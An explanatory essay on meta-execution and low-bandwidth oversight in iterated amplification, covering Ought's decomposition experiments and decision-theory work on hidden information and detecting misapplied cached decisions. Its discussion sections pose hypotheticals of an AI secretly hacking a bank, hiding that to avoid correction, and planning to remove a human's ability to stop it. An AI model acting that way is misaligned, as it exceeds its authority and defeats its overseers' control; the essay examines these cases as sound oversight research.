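In ordinary amplification, a worker reads a question and chooses an action, such as asking a sub-question. Meta-execution makes that choice a separate task. As Ought describes it, the system puts whatever the worker would have seen behind a pointer and asks other workers, "What action should we take in context #1?"

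The hidden context is a tree of messages, each a short text that may contain pointers to other messages. In Ought's example, #1 is a question that starts with the word #2 and continues with the words #3. Opening #2 shows only that the word starts with the letter #4, and a worker has to open #4 to see that the letter is R.

A worker can open a pointer, bring in a new worker, or send another worker a message and see the reply. When she sends her own reply to whoever asked her, her task ends. Suppose a tenant writes to the housing office about a broken boiler:

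| What a worker can see | What she does |
|---|---|
| "What should we do about #1?" | Asks "What does #1 ask for?" |
| "What does #1 ask for?" | Opens #1 |
| The same question, and "a letter with first sentence #2 and remaining sentences #3" | Asks "Does #2 contain a request?" |
| "What should we do about #1?" and the answer "It asks for #4" | Asks "Who deals with #4?" |
| All that, and the answer "#5" | Replies "Forward #1 to #5" |

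The worker who decides to forward the letter never learns that it is about a boiler. Her decision would be the same for a letter about a parking permit, so the system can reuse it there. In the earlier example of counting a list, pointers made six cached decisions work for every list, but only for that one question. Here the question is hidden too, so one decision can serve many different tasks, and the decision in the first row of the table applies to any message.

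The final reply is also a message, which the software has to turn into a real action. The software can request the first character of the reply, then the rest. To identify the character, it can request the character's code number, then query whether that number is zero and whether it is even or odd. In the extreme case, the whole output comes from yes-or-no answers. Christiano's example of a starting budget is a billion operations. Paying people to perform that many steps would be infeasible, so the scheme depends on networks that learn to imitate them.

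### Keeping attacks out of view

Christiano's goal was security amplification, making a group harder to manipulate than any of its members. This works only if every piece that someone reads is simpler than the simplest attack.

This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano imagined someone picking questions at random, in a broad and well-meaning way, and wrote µ(Q) for the probability of picking question Q. The complexity of Q is then

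k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Half the time, the person picks a random question and then takes one of the N sub-questions that come up in answering it. If Q′ comes up in answering Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

For example, "When did #1 happen?" can come from asking whether #1 caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose 100 equally likely questions lead to this sub-question, and each has 16 sub-questions. The sub-question is at least 100/32, or about three times, as likely as any one of those questions, so it is less complex. With only 20 such questions, the formula would no longer guarantee this. A sub-question therefore has to leave out enough that nobody could easily guess where it came from, and replacing a name with a pointer helps. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected to find a better one.

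Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million (10⁸) random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. Testing the lower figure is feasible. Ten people who each tried a question every 30 seconds would get through about two million a year, and he thought that favoring suspicious questions could make the search 10 to 1,000 times as effective.

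William Saunders worked out how much a person could read within these limits. A set of 10⁸ possible inputs allows about ten words of typical English, or any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A set of 10³⁰ allows about 38 words of typical English, or any seven from the same vocabulary.

### Translating a sentence in pieces

Christiano accepted that the group would lose some abilities. Someone who learned French from examples may translate well without being able to explain how, and she can use that knowledge only by reading the sentence. In meta-execution, nobody reads the whole sentence. After enough splitting, the overseer may know no French and have to rely on advice such as consulting a dictionary.

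The computer engineer Wei Dai, who had suggested the translation example, continued the argument in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* In the discussion that followed, Dai asked how a group would work out the meaning of a 20-word English sentence about a school class. Christiano sketched a procedure in which a worker sees the sentence only as a pointer and goes through the ways to split it in two. One split gives "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". For each split, she asks other workers for the likely meanings of both parts, and then of each combination of those meanings. The other workers can split their phrases in the same way.

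If they repeated this down to single words for a 20-word sentence, they would ask about phrases more than a billion times (3¹⁹). But the sentence contains at most 210 different phrases, so saving and reusing the answers would remove nearly all of this work.

Eventually, a worker has to say what a phrase means. One of Christiano's examples is "something you design for the present". A worker could answer that it refers to a thing, that the speaker is addressing someone who designs such things, and that they are for use at the time of designing. This takes ordinary knowledge of English that would be hard to program. She might also read "present" as a gift, so that the phrase could refer to wrapping paper. But she can't judge which meaning the writer intended, because she can't see the rest of the text. Other workers have to compare the two meanings from descriptions. A translator who could see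 the whole page would probably choose correctly without noticing the ambiguity.

Dai had picked the sentence about the class because it is subtly ambiguous. It could mean that some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined children generally were. Christiano's procedure finds the first meaning fairly directly. He thought finding the second might require a search through a very large database of similar phrases.

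### Wei Dai's objection

Dai argued that splitting tasks would damage the overseer's judgment about safety in the same way. The essay is about corrigibility, by which Dai meant roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. The argument has four steps:

1. To help someone safely, an overseer has to understand what the person means, predict what they would object to and leave them in control.
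2. She does this partly with knowledge that she can't put into words. Like a translator's, it comes into play only when she sees a whole request and its background.
3. Meta-execution never shows her a whole request.
4. She therefore can't use that knowledge, and a system trained on her decisions can't learn it from her.

Dai expected the resulting system to take requests too literally. It would also misread ambiguous ones without realizing it, since people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence has two meanings.

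The group could try to get the knowledge it lacks from books, recordings or people outside it. Christiano suggested this for translation, where the group could learn when to rely on a human translator. Dai replied that this would bring back the original problem. If the system shows outsiders large pieces of a task, an attack could corrupt them too, and if it shows them small pieces, they can't use their knowledge either.

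The overseer's instructions have to cover whatever she can't judge for herself. Saunders suggested AI researchers could spend a long time working out how to detect ambiguities and then train her to do it. Dai thought such training would amount to an algorithm, with the overseers as "human transistors", and asked why the researchers wouldn't just run it on a computer.

Christiano gave two reasons. Amplification could train a fast network to approximate a procedure that is far too slow to run directly, and a person who sees only a few words can still do much more than hand-written code. He considered the first reason more important, but Dai pointed out that it doesn't require a human overseer.

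### How much the overseer has to pass on

Christiano mainly replied that the overseer needs to pass on less than Dai assumed. Dai had described an AI that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence and expected competence to improve as the group grew. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack to prevent the user from correcting it. Dai acknowledged misunderstanding Christiano's use of the word, and Christiano called the essay a reasonable but not decisive objection.

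Even this narrower goal depends on careful instructions. A group might ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Whoever answers the second question will pursue a rough estimate of the user's wishes as if it were exact, with no reason to check with the user. Christiano suggests asking instead what to do given that the estimate is only a best guess. Few people would spot the difference without training, and Dai and Saunders both misread the passage where Christiano first explained it.

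Christiano also expected an overseer to notice if a plan included taking away a "meddlesome human's" ability to stop the system. She probably would if she read those words, but in meta-execution she may see only "How can we stop #1 from doing #2?" and be unable to tell whether #1 is a burglar or the user. She would have to ask, and she would do so every time only if her instructions required it. On this point, Dai's objection seems to hold even for Christiano's narrower goal.

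Saunders thought that many people had conflated two schemes. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of the material as she can. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else along unread. Developers could record her response to every input in that set and replace her with the resulting table, so anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that she could.

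High-bandwidth overseers keep their common sense, but one manipulated worker could spread the attack to the others. Saunders argued that with low-bandwidth overseers, the system no longer learns to reason from people in the usual sense, because people have to work out explicit methods of reasoning for it to learn. Christiano was mainly confident in the low-bandwidth scheme, so it would be a mistake for someone who finds the high-bandwidth scheme plausible to count his confidence as further support for it.

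Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection that applies to both schemes. It draws on philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Yudkowsky remarked that this person would have no say in what the room ordered at a restaurant. In the same way, honest workers can't keep a plan honest if it relies on ideas that none of them understands.

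Yudkowsky gave the example of a team whose members know only arithmetic and have one day each, long enough to learn some algebra. He didn't see how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, except by operating a machine they didn't understand. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that harmful goals come from particular kinds of optimization, which the workers could learn to avoid. He hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions, and testing them.

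### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought had begun testing how well people can divide up a problem. From September to November 2018, it ran an experiment that Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that require programming. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before someone new took over.

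The 103 players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so the low success rate wasn't simply due to a lack of time. But the time was spread unevenly across problems, and only 25 problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient, but noted that they hadn't compared them rigorously.

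The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never found a mistake in one line of code. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. One participant recalled needing the whole ten minutes to read a ten-page document. This player made the most progress when earlier players had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

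The relay limited players' time, but every player could read the original problem and all the notes, which makes it much closer to high-bandwidth oversight. Saunders argued that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, the low-bandwidth version will fail too. The relay doesn't show that high-bandwidth oversight fails, since better notes and more practice might have helped. Goldhaber later said that Ought hadn't learned much from it about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the result.

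Ought also ran experiments in which people worked on separate branches of a tree of questions. To save effort, Ought (2018) added "oracles", participants with full background information and no limit on their work, to answer the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether splitting works. This was sensible for research, but it means that isolated people didn't do all the work in a completed tree.

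### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers to having them evaluate answers. Evaluating is often easier, and judges can concentrate on the disputed part of the tree of sub-questions. A judge with limited access to a text had to choose between two answers, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert. She could ask sub-questions, which both experts could also answer, and other judges would choose between those answers. At the bottom of the tree, a judge had to decide without asking further sub-questions.

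Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that this had not yet worked reliably for questions about a text. Participants also didn't discover good strategies on their own. This fits the concern that an overseer with little context depends heavily on her instructions.

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had people evaluate short, structured arguments for claims about movie reviews, with each person seeing only a small part. When the main claim had no levels of argument beneath it, people did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels, they did better than chance across a range of settings. With two levels, they were also more likely to find at least one doubtful step in the argument for a false claim.

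However, participants disagreed a great deal, and the results were sensitive to how Ought combined their judgments. Disagreement matters more as arguments get longer. If each judge wrongly rejected a sound step 10% of the time, a sound ten-step argument would be accepted only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged limitations in its methods. The experiment is still the best evidence here that isolated people can collectively detect something that a person can't from the claim alone.

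Giving a judge more arguments doesn't always make up for what she can't see. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), crowdworkers had limited time to look at a passage before answering difficult multiple-choice questions. Reading counter-arguments did not make them more accurate. Later experiments at New York University used experienced debaters and longer preparation. The judges saw only the excerpts the debaters chose and were right 84% of the time.

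### Splitting problems for language models

Language models can take many more small steps than volunteers can. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, tested this with GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. The model either gave the answer directly or worked through the problem one step at a time:

| Levels of nesting | Correct, one step at a time | Correct, answering directly |
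|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% |

With three levels, working in steps made GPT-3 almost 11 times as accurate, but it still got more than four-fifths of the problems wrong. EleutherAI points out that every step has to be right for the final answer to be right.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer models make fewer such errors. GPT-5 succeeded with documents it could not read whole, which shows how well a model can now direct work on text it mostly hasn't seen. But it could open any part of the text, and a low-bandwidth overseer can't. These tests also had fixed correct answers, and none required the model to recognize that a user would regret a request. The results therefore answer some of Yudkowsky's doubts about what small pieces of work can achieve, but not Dai's doubts about whether the overseer can still judge well when the work is split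 up.

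## How people choose when information is withheld

Dai's worry was that an overseer who sees less will judge worse. Decision theorists have a measure of how much worse, called the value of information. Let x stand for the hidden content, a for an action and u(a, x) for how good the result would be. The value of information is

E[maxₐ u(a, x)] − maxₐ E[u(a, x)],

where E is the average over everything that x might be. In the first term, the overseer sees x and picks the best action for it. In the second, she has to pick one action for every x. The difference is the most that a look at x could be worth to her.

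The formula assumes that the overseer makes the best choice given what she can see. Real people may not, and they sometimes turn down useful information that is freely available.

### One file and ten thousand

The clerk has to decide whether to forward an unopened file to a contractor. Forwarding gains 1 point if the file is harmless and loses 10 if it is sensitive. Holding it back scores 0. If 5% of such files are sensitive, forwarding gains 0.45 points on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10), so it is the right choice for someone who can't look. If she could look first, she would forward only the harmless files and gain 0.95 points on average, which is 0.5 more than she gains without looking.

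If there is only one file, she may reasonably not bother to open it. But if the software applies her recorded decision to 10,000 files, it will forward about 500 sensitive ones. Each is a silent misfire, even though her uninformed choice was right. The rule gains about 4,500 points and misses another 5,000. She could recover the missed points by opening every file, but at two minutes each that would take her 333 hours.

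She doesn't need to read the whole text, because the best action depends only on whether the file is sensitive. A yes-or-no answer to that question would be worth the full 0.5 points. The planner in FIDES gets such an answer from its quarantined model. Even an unreliable answer helps. A detector that catches 80% of the sensitive files and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would raise the average from 0.45 to about 0.80.

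The right choice also depends on how common sensitive files are. If their share is p, forwarding gains 1 − 11p on average, which is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%:

| Share of sensitive files | Always forwarding | Best choice without looking | Looking first | Value of a look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
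| 20% | −1.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Looking helps her most when she would otherwise be undecided. Above 1 in 11, she should hold files back even without looking, but replaying the cached decision still forwards them. At 20%, replaying it scores 2 points less per file than looking would. Of that loss, 0.8 points come from not looking and 1.2 from repeating a choice she would no longer make.

The software can't detect the change, because the share of sensitive files isn't on her screen and the context still matches. Her choice also depends on what she believes about files in general, and that belief can go out of date.

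### When the hidden content makes no difference

The value of information is zero if one action is best whatever x turns out to be. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage based a principle on such cases, using a story that Pearl (2016) retells in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. A businessman is considering buying a property, and the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it even without knowing who will win.

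In general, the sure-thing principle holds that if someone prefers an action under every possible value of x, she should also choose it when x is unknown. In terms of the formula, if u(a, x) > u(b, x) for every x, then

E[u(a, x)] > E[u(b, x)],

whatever the probabilities are.

Reuse is safest in these cases. If the clerk's rule is to make a secure backup of each file before anyone edits it, she would probably want the backup whatever the file contains, so her informed and uninformed choices would agree for every file. This doesn't depend on how common sensitive files are, so a rise in their share wouldn't matter, although the same rise turned the forwarding rule from a good decision into a bad one.

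The argument requires that the action not change the probabilities of x. An £80 boiler service makes a breakdown less likely, so a tenant deciding whether to buy one can't use the same probabilities for both options, and can't reject the service by reasoning that it wastes money whether or not the boiler is going to break down. Forwarding a file doesn't change what is in it. But colleagues who learn that the office backs up or forwards everything may, over time, change what they save there.

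### The disjunction effect

People don't always seem to follow the principle. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine they had just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The students then chose whether to take it again.

One group of 98 students answered three versions of the question. In the first, they had won the first gamble. In the next, a week later, they had lost it. Ten days after that, they had to decide without knowing the result. Tversky and Shafir also gave each version to a separate group of 71 students. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, list the percentages who chose to gamble again:

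| What the students knew | Same students each time | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| They had won | 69% | 69% |
| They had lost | 59% | 57% |
| They didn't know the result | 36% | 38% |

Tversky and Shafir named this pattern the disjunction effect, after the logical term for an "either-or" statement. They suggested that people may have good but different reasons to accept in each case. A student who has won can afford to risk some of the winnings, and one who has lost may want a chance to recover the money. A student who doesn't know the result has no clear reason to accept, and may be reluctant to think through both possibilities.

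In another version, students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, turn it down, or pay a small fee to decide later. Students who would learn their results in the meantime were more inclined to pay the fee than those who already knew they had passed or those who already knew they had failed. Students who knew their results could see the holiday as a reward for passing or a consolation for failing.

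The clerk could make a similar mistake with a closed letter from a tenant. She might pass a complaint to her manager because it needs a reply, and an offer to help with repairs because the manager would welcome it. But if she can't tell which it is, she may leave it in the tray. The software would then leave every such letter in the tray, which is wrong for all of them, whereas the forwarding rule was wrong for only 5%.

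Tversky and Shafir also found that people followed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would choose under each outcome. An interface could therefore ask the clerk what she would do if the letter were a complaint, and if it were an offer, before it records her decision. Answering takes her a moment, and the questions reveal nothing about the letter.

### What later experiments found

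The gamble result has not replicated well. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, repeated the gamble with stakes equivalent to the original, with lower stakes and with real money, and found no significant effect. In one of their experiments, the same 35 people answered all three versions of the question. Only 9% accepted after both a win and a loss but declined when they didn't know the outcome, compared with 27% of Tversky and Shafir's students.

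Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated both problems with 890 people online. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. For the paying-to-wait problem, V was 0.30, slightly above the original 0.22. For the gamble, it was 0.11, down from 0.26, and the margin of error included zero. The results were similar whether each person answered one version or all of them.

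In an online study of 1,119 people, Broekaert and colleagues found that question order affected participants who disliked risk. They gambled less when they didn't know the first result, but only if they had already answered the questions where they did know it. If the unknown case came first, they gambled more in it than in either known case. Participants more comfortable with risk showed neither pattern. An overseer's blind decisions might similarly depend on whether she has just worked with files she could read, which is another reason to give successive steps to different people.

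There is also a problem with how researchers have interpreted the percentages. *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2024) gives an example in which half of the people would gamble again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. Then 50% gamble after a known win, 50% after a known loss, and 0% when they don't know the result, which looks like an extreme disjunction effect. But nobody has broken the sure-thing principle, because nobody would gamble in both known cases.

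They derive a test that avoids this mistake. Let W, L and U be the shares of people who gamble after a win, after a loss and without knowing. At least W + L − 1 of the population must be willing to gamble in both known cases, and by the sure-thing principle these people should also gamble in the unknown case. The people who gamble in neither known case should decline. So if everyone follows the principle,

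W + L − 1 ≤ U ≤ W + L.

For Tversky and Shafir's separate groups, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.26. The actual share, 0.38, is above this limit, so the percentages are compatible with every student having followed the principle.

Looking at how each student answered all three versions adds little to the overall percentages. Forty students accepted after both a win and a loss, and 26 of those 40 declined when they didn't know the outcome. But if every student had a 69% chance of accepting after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% without knowing, independently each time, we would expect 26% of all the students to show this pattern (0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64), almost exactly the share who did. People may answer the same question differently on different days, and Broekaert and colleagues warn against treating each set of answers as a fixed strategy. In their own study, they found no evidence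 that people broke the principle itself.

The holiday result is more reliable, but it needs the same caution. A student who would go only if she passed has a good reason to pay for a delay, but the fee is wasted if she would go either way. If overseers behave like a student who pays anyway, they will open files that can't change their decision, which makes the recorded decisions less reusable.

### Choosing not to look

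People may also look too little. An overseer who is given pointers to files often decides for herself whether to open them, and she may have reasons not to.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied this with a game in which one person divides money with a stranger. In the basic version, she can take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or they can each get $5. In another version, she sees only her own payoffs, and there is an even chance that the stranger's are swapped, so that the stranger gets $5 if she takes $6 and $1 if she takes $5. She can click a button to find out for free.

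We can apply the formula to somebody who cares equally about both people's money. Without looking, she should take the $6. The stranger gets $3 on average either way, so the total averages $9. If she looks, she can get a total of $10 in one case and $11 in the other, or $10.50 on average. Looking is therefore worth $1.50 to her, but nothing to somebody who cares only about her own money.

Dana and colleagues found that people were significantly less generous when they could leave the consequences uncertain. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people from similar experiments. They found that 40% of participants avoided the information and the option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points.

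The usual explanation is that people want to be selfish without feeling or appearing selfish. But anyone who doesn't click has a good reason to take the $6, even if she was merely not paying attention. To separate these motives, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, gave the same people several versions of the game, with charities in place of the stranger:

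| Decision | Stayed ignorant | Change in choices when ignorance was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Between oneself and a charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points more selfish |
| Between two charities, one option fairer and the other giving more in total | 20.4% | 12.5 points more toward the larger total |
| Between two charities, one option clearly better | 13.5% | 5.7 points more toward the worse option |

People avoided information nearly as often when they had no money at stake. Even when a click could only help them give more to charity, about one in seven didn't click. Tho Pesch and colleagues compared each person's choices across the versions and estimated that only 21% of those who stayed ignorant in the first version fitted the usual explanation. About a third fitted inattention, and 19% fitted a dislike of making trade-offs. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred motives from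 patterns of choices. The people who dropped out during the study were also less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed.

An overseer may leave a file closed without any selfish motive. The clerk may be tired, or she may not want to choose between two tenants who both need the same flat. If opening a file takes an extra click, some files will stay closed because that is the default. The trace shows that she didn't look, but not why. A cache or a network trained on the trace would repeat her choice as if she had judged that the content didn't matter.

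It is risky to let someone decide alone whether to see content they would then have to deal with. In the forwarding example, an office could calculate that a look is worth 0.5 points and require one whenever looking would lose fewer points than that. This would at least take the decision away from someone with a reason to avoid bad news.

### Choosing without knowing one's own position

People sometimes make better choices because they lack information, even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people would choose just principles for a society if they didn't know what position they would have in it, because behind this "veil of ignorance" they couldn't favor themselves. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on Rawls's idea and on research into deliberate ignorance to look for ways to avoid bias in real decisions.

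Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested how people choose when they don't know their own position. Their five studies included 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus with the help of an AI assistant. Some fields had many trees and others few. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Participants in the control condition knew their own field before they chose, while the others chose behind the veil and learned their field afterwards.

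In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst off, although the economist John Harsanyi had predicted that they would maximize the total, which is also the best choice for somebody who cares only about their own average harvest.

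Many participants cited fairness when explaining their choice. In the first study, such explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by one statistical measure, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. However, participants gave their reasons after the harvest, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

Weidinger and colleagues then assigned each person a random new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had benefited them but would now leave them without help. In the second study, the following percentages stood by their choice:

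| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Knew their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Choosing behind the veil was associated with a more lasting commitment only among people who had chosen to help the worst off. Most of those who had chosen the largest harvest switched once it no longer benefited them, whether or not they had known their field when they first chose.

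The difference between 66% and 30% doesn't necessarily mean the veil changed anyone's values. People who knew they had a poor field had a reason to help the worst off whether they were fair-minded or selfish, and the selfish ones would switch after moving to a better field. Behind the veil, selfish people had no such reason to choose that principle, so the group that chose it may have contained more fair-minded people from the start. This hardly matters to an office that wants a fair rule, because the veil keeps self-interest out of the choice either way.

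The second decision was also hypothetical, and the bonus was at most £1.50. Someone with a job or a home at stake might be less willing to stand by an earlier choice.

These results bear on which of the two standards of faithfulness to use. A participant's own field is irrelevant to which principle is fair, so the choice she makes without knowing it is arguably better. But a file's sensitivity directly affects whether it should be forwarded, so there the informed choice should count. A clerk who allocates flats might need to be told whether an applicant uses a wheelchair but kept from knowing whether the applicant is her cousin.

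The information people still have can matter too. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", though participants still saw bar charts of the results. The veil then had no significant effect on their choices, and people who had chosen behind it were no more likely to stand by their choice than people who had chosen without it. With only 235 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But a low-bandwidth overseer, who often sees labels instead of descriptions, might also fail to apply a sense of fairness that she would have used if she had read a description of the choice.

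## Detecting decisions reused where they do not fit

Since silent misfires don't announce themselves, somebody has to build checks that look for them.

### How errors add up

Caching changes the pattern of errors as well as the amount of human work. Measuring a list of 1,000 elements took 5,002 actions but only six distinct decisions. Suppose people take every action themselves, and each action goes wrong independently 0.1% of the time. The chance that all of them are right is

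0.999^5002 ≈ 0.7%.

Nearly every count then contains mistakes, about five on average. The chance that six cached decisions are all correct is 0.999^6, or about 99.4%. Otherwise, at least one row of the table is wrong, and the software repeats the mistake every time it uses that row.

If people make independent mistakes, a second team will probably get a different count, which shows that something went wrong. But rerunning the cached decisions gives the same wrong answer. However, several people can review six rows in a few minutes, and correcting a row fixes every later use of it.

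A neural network that imitates the workers can make a new mistake in any context it hasn't seen. In the 2018 talks, Ought warned that even a fairly low rate of wrongly confident actions could lead to a series of inappropriate ones, since each action helps create the next context.

### Checking the content and the case

The check that takes the least effort is to confirm that the hidden content is of the expected kind. Ordinary code can do this for every pointer before the software replays a decision, without showing the content to anyone. The clerk's rule for drafts assumes that they are text documents, so if the code finds a database backup in Drafts, it can stop and report the problem. But the check misses file #4127, the signed agreement, because it is a text document like the others.

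When the software asks the clerk what to do, she can infer that the file is unusual, because she knows that ordinary files don't reach her. Her answer applies only to files that failed the same check, so the software should record why it asked as part of her context.

Next, the software can compare the new case with the ones the overseer had in mind. This is easier if she writes down her assumptions along with her rule. For example, forwarding unread files was the right choice only while fewer than 1 in 11 were sensitive. The detector in that example caught 80% of sensitive files and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. It would flag about 9% of all files if 5% were sensitive, and 20% if 20% were. The office could stop forwarding once the detector flags more than about 12% of files, the rate expected when 1 in 11 are sensitive, and no person would have to read a file to check.

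Comparing only what the clerk sees would miss this change, just as semantic caches can match questions that need different answers.

### Abstaining when unsure

A system can also abstain and leave a case to a person. The safest version acts only on exact matches, but Ought noted in 2017 that a dialogue system built this way would almost never reply. A system that generalizes needs some estimate of whether its action is right.

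Selective prediction uses such an estimate to decide which cases to handle. Researchers describe the result with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles, and selective risk is the share of those that it gets wrong. If a right action gains g points, a wrong one loses l, and abstaining scores zero, the system should act only when its probability of being right is above

l / (g + l).

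Forwarding a harmless file gained 1 point and forwarding a sensitive one lost 10, so the threshold there is 10/11, or about 91%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents a method for choosing the threshold from labeled examples. The developer sets a maximum selective risk, and the method guarantees with high confidence that the network stays below it.

The probabilities may not be reliable in a new setting. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate scorer to decide which of a language model's answers to release. On trivia questions like those in its training, the scorer released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a different set of questions, 43% of the answers the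 scorer released were wrong, and it scored slightly worse than a system that always abstains. Automatic grading caused some of the errors, but correcting those that a reviewer found did not raise the score above zero.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible actions for each case. Suppose a network gives probabilities for the clerk's actions, and the developer has n cases, not used in training, in which her action is known. For each case, the developer calculates

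sᵢ = 1 − P(aᵢ | cᵢ),

which is high when the network gave her actual action a low probability. Let q be the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate the developer will accept. For a new context c, the set is

C(c) = {a : 1 − P(a | c) ≤ q}.

If α is 5% and there are 99 cases, q is the 95th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 20%. The software acts if the set contains only one action and asks the clerk otherwise.

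*Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) guarantees that if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the set contains the right action with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k / (n + 1). The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, although a poor network will produce larger sets and more questions.

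The guarantee covers only the average over all cases. Suppose the software processes 1,000 files with α at 5%, acts on 200 of them and asks about 800. It may miss the right action in 50 files, and all 50 could be among the 200 it handled alone, for an error rate of 25%. Terven and colleagues distinguish the overall error rate from the rate among released answers. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) adds that the guarantee doesn't apply to each subgroup separately. If 10% of the files are legal papers, the sets could miss the right action for half of them and still include it 95% of the time overall.

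The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the old ones. The network that had never seen a folder called Signed Drafts gave "delete" a probability of 90%. With the threshold above, the set contains only "delete", so the software deletes the papers without asking. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that a change in the inputs can make the method fail badly even if the right response to each input stays the same. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), developers can correct for some changes by giving the old cases different weights, mainly when only the mix of inputs or only the mix of right answers has changed. For changes of an unknown kind, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that keep adjusting as cases arrive. These methods guarantee the error rate only on average over the whole stream, so many errors could still occur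 in the same week.

If the developer calibrates the software with the clerk's uninformed choices, the guarantee covers only those choices. She always deletes drafts, so a confident prediction that she would delete #4127 is correct. For the guarantee to cover her informed choices, she would have to open the files in the calibration cases. Even then, if the software sees only what the clerk saw, it can't tell #4127 from the other drafts, so it can only abstain on all of them or on none.

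Whom the software asks also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule that passes a case to a person only if the software's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. A clerk with the same folder tree on her screen would delete #4127 too, so asking her wastes time unless she can open it.

### Predicting what people would conclude

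Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* project, a collaboration with researchers at Oxford, was an early attempt to build software that detects when it can predict people's judgments. In unfamiliar cases, the software was supposed to ask a person or take an action known to be safe. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes the results.

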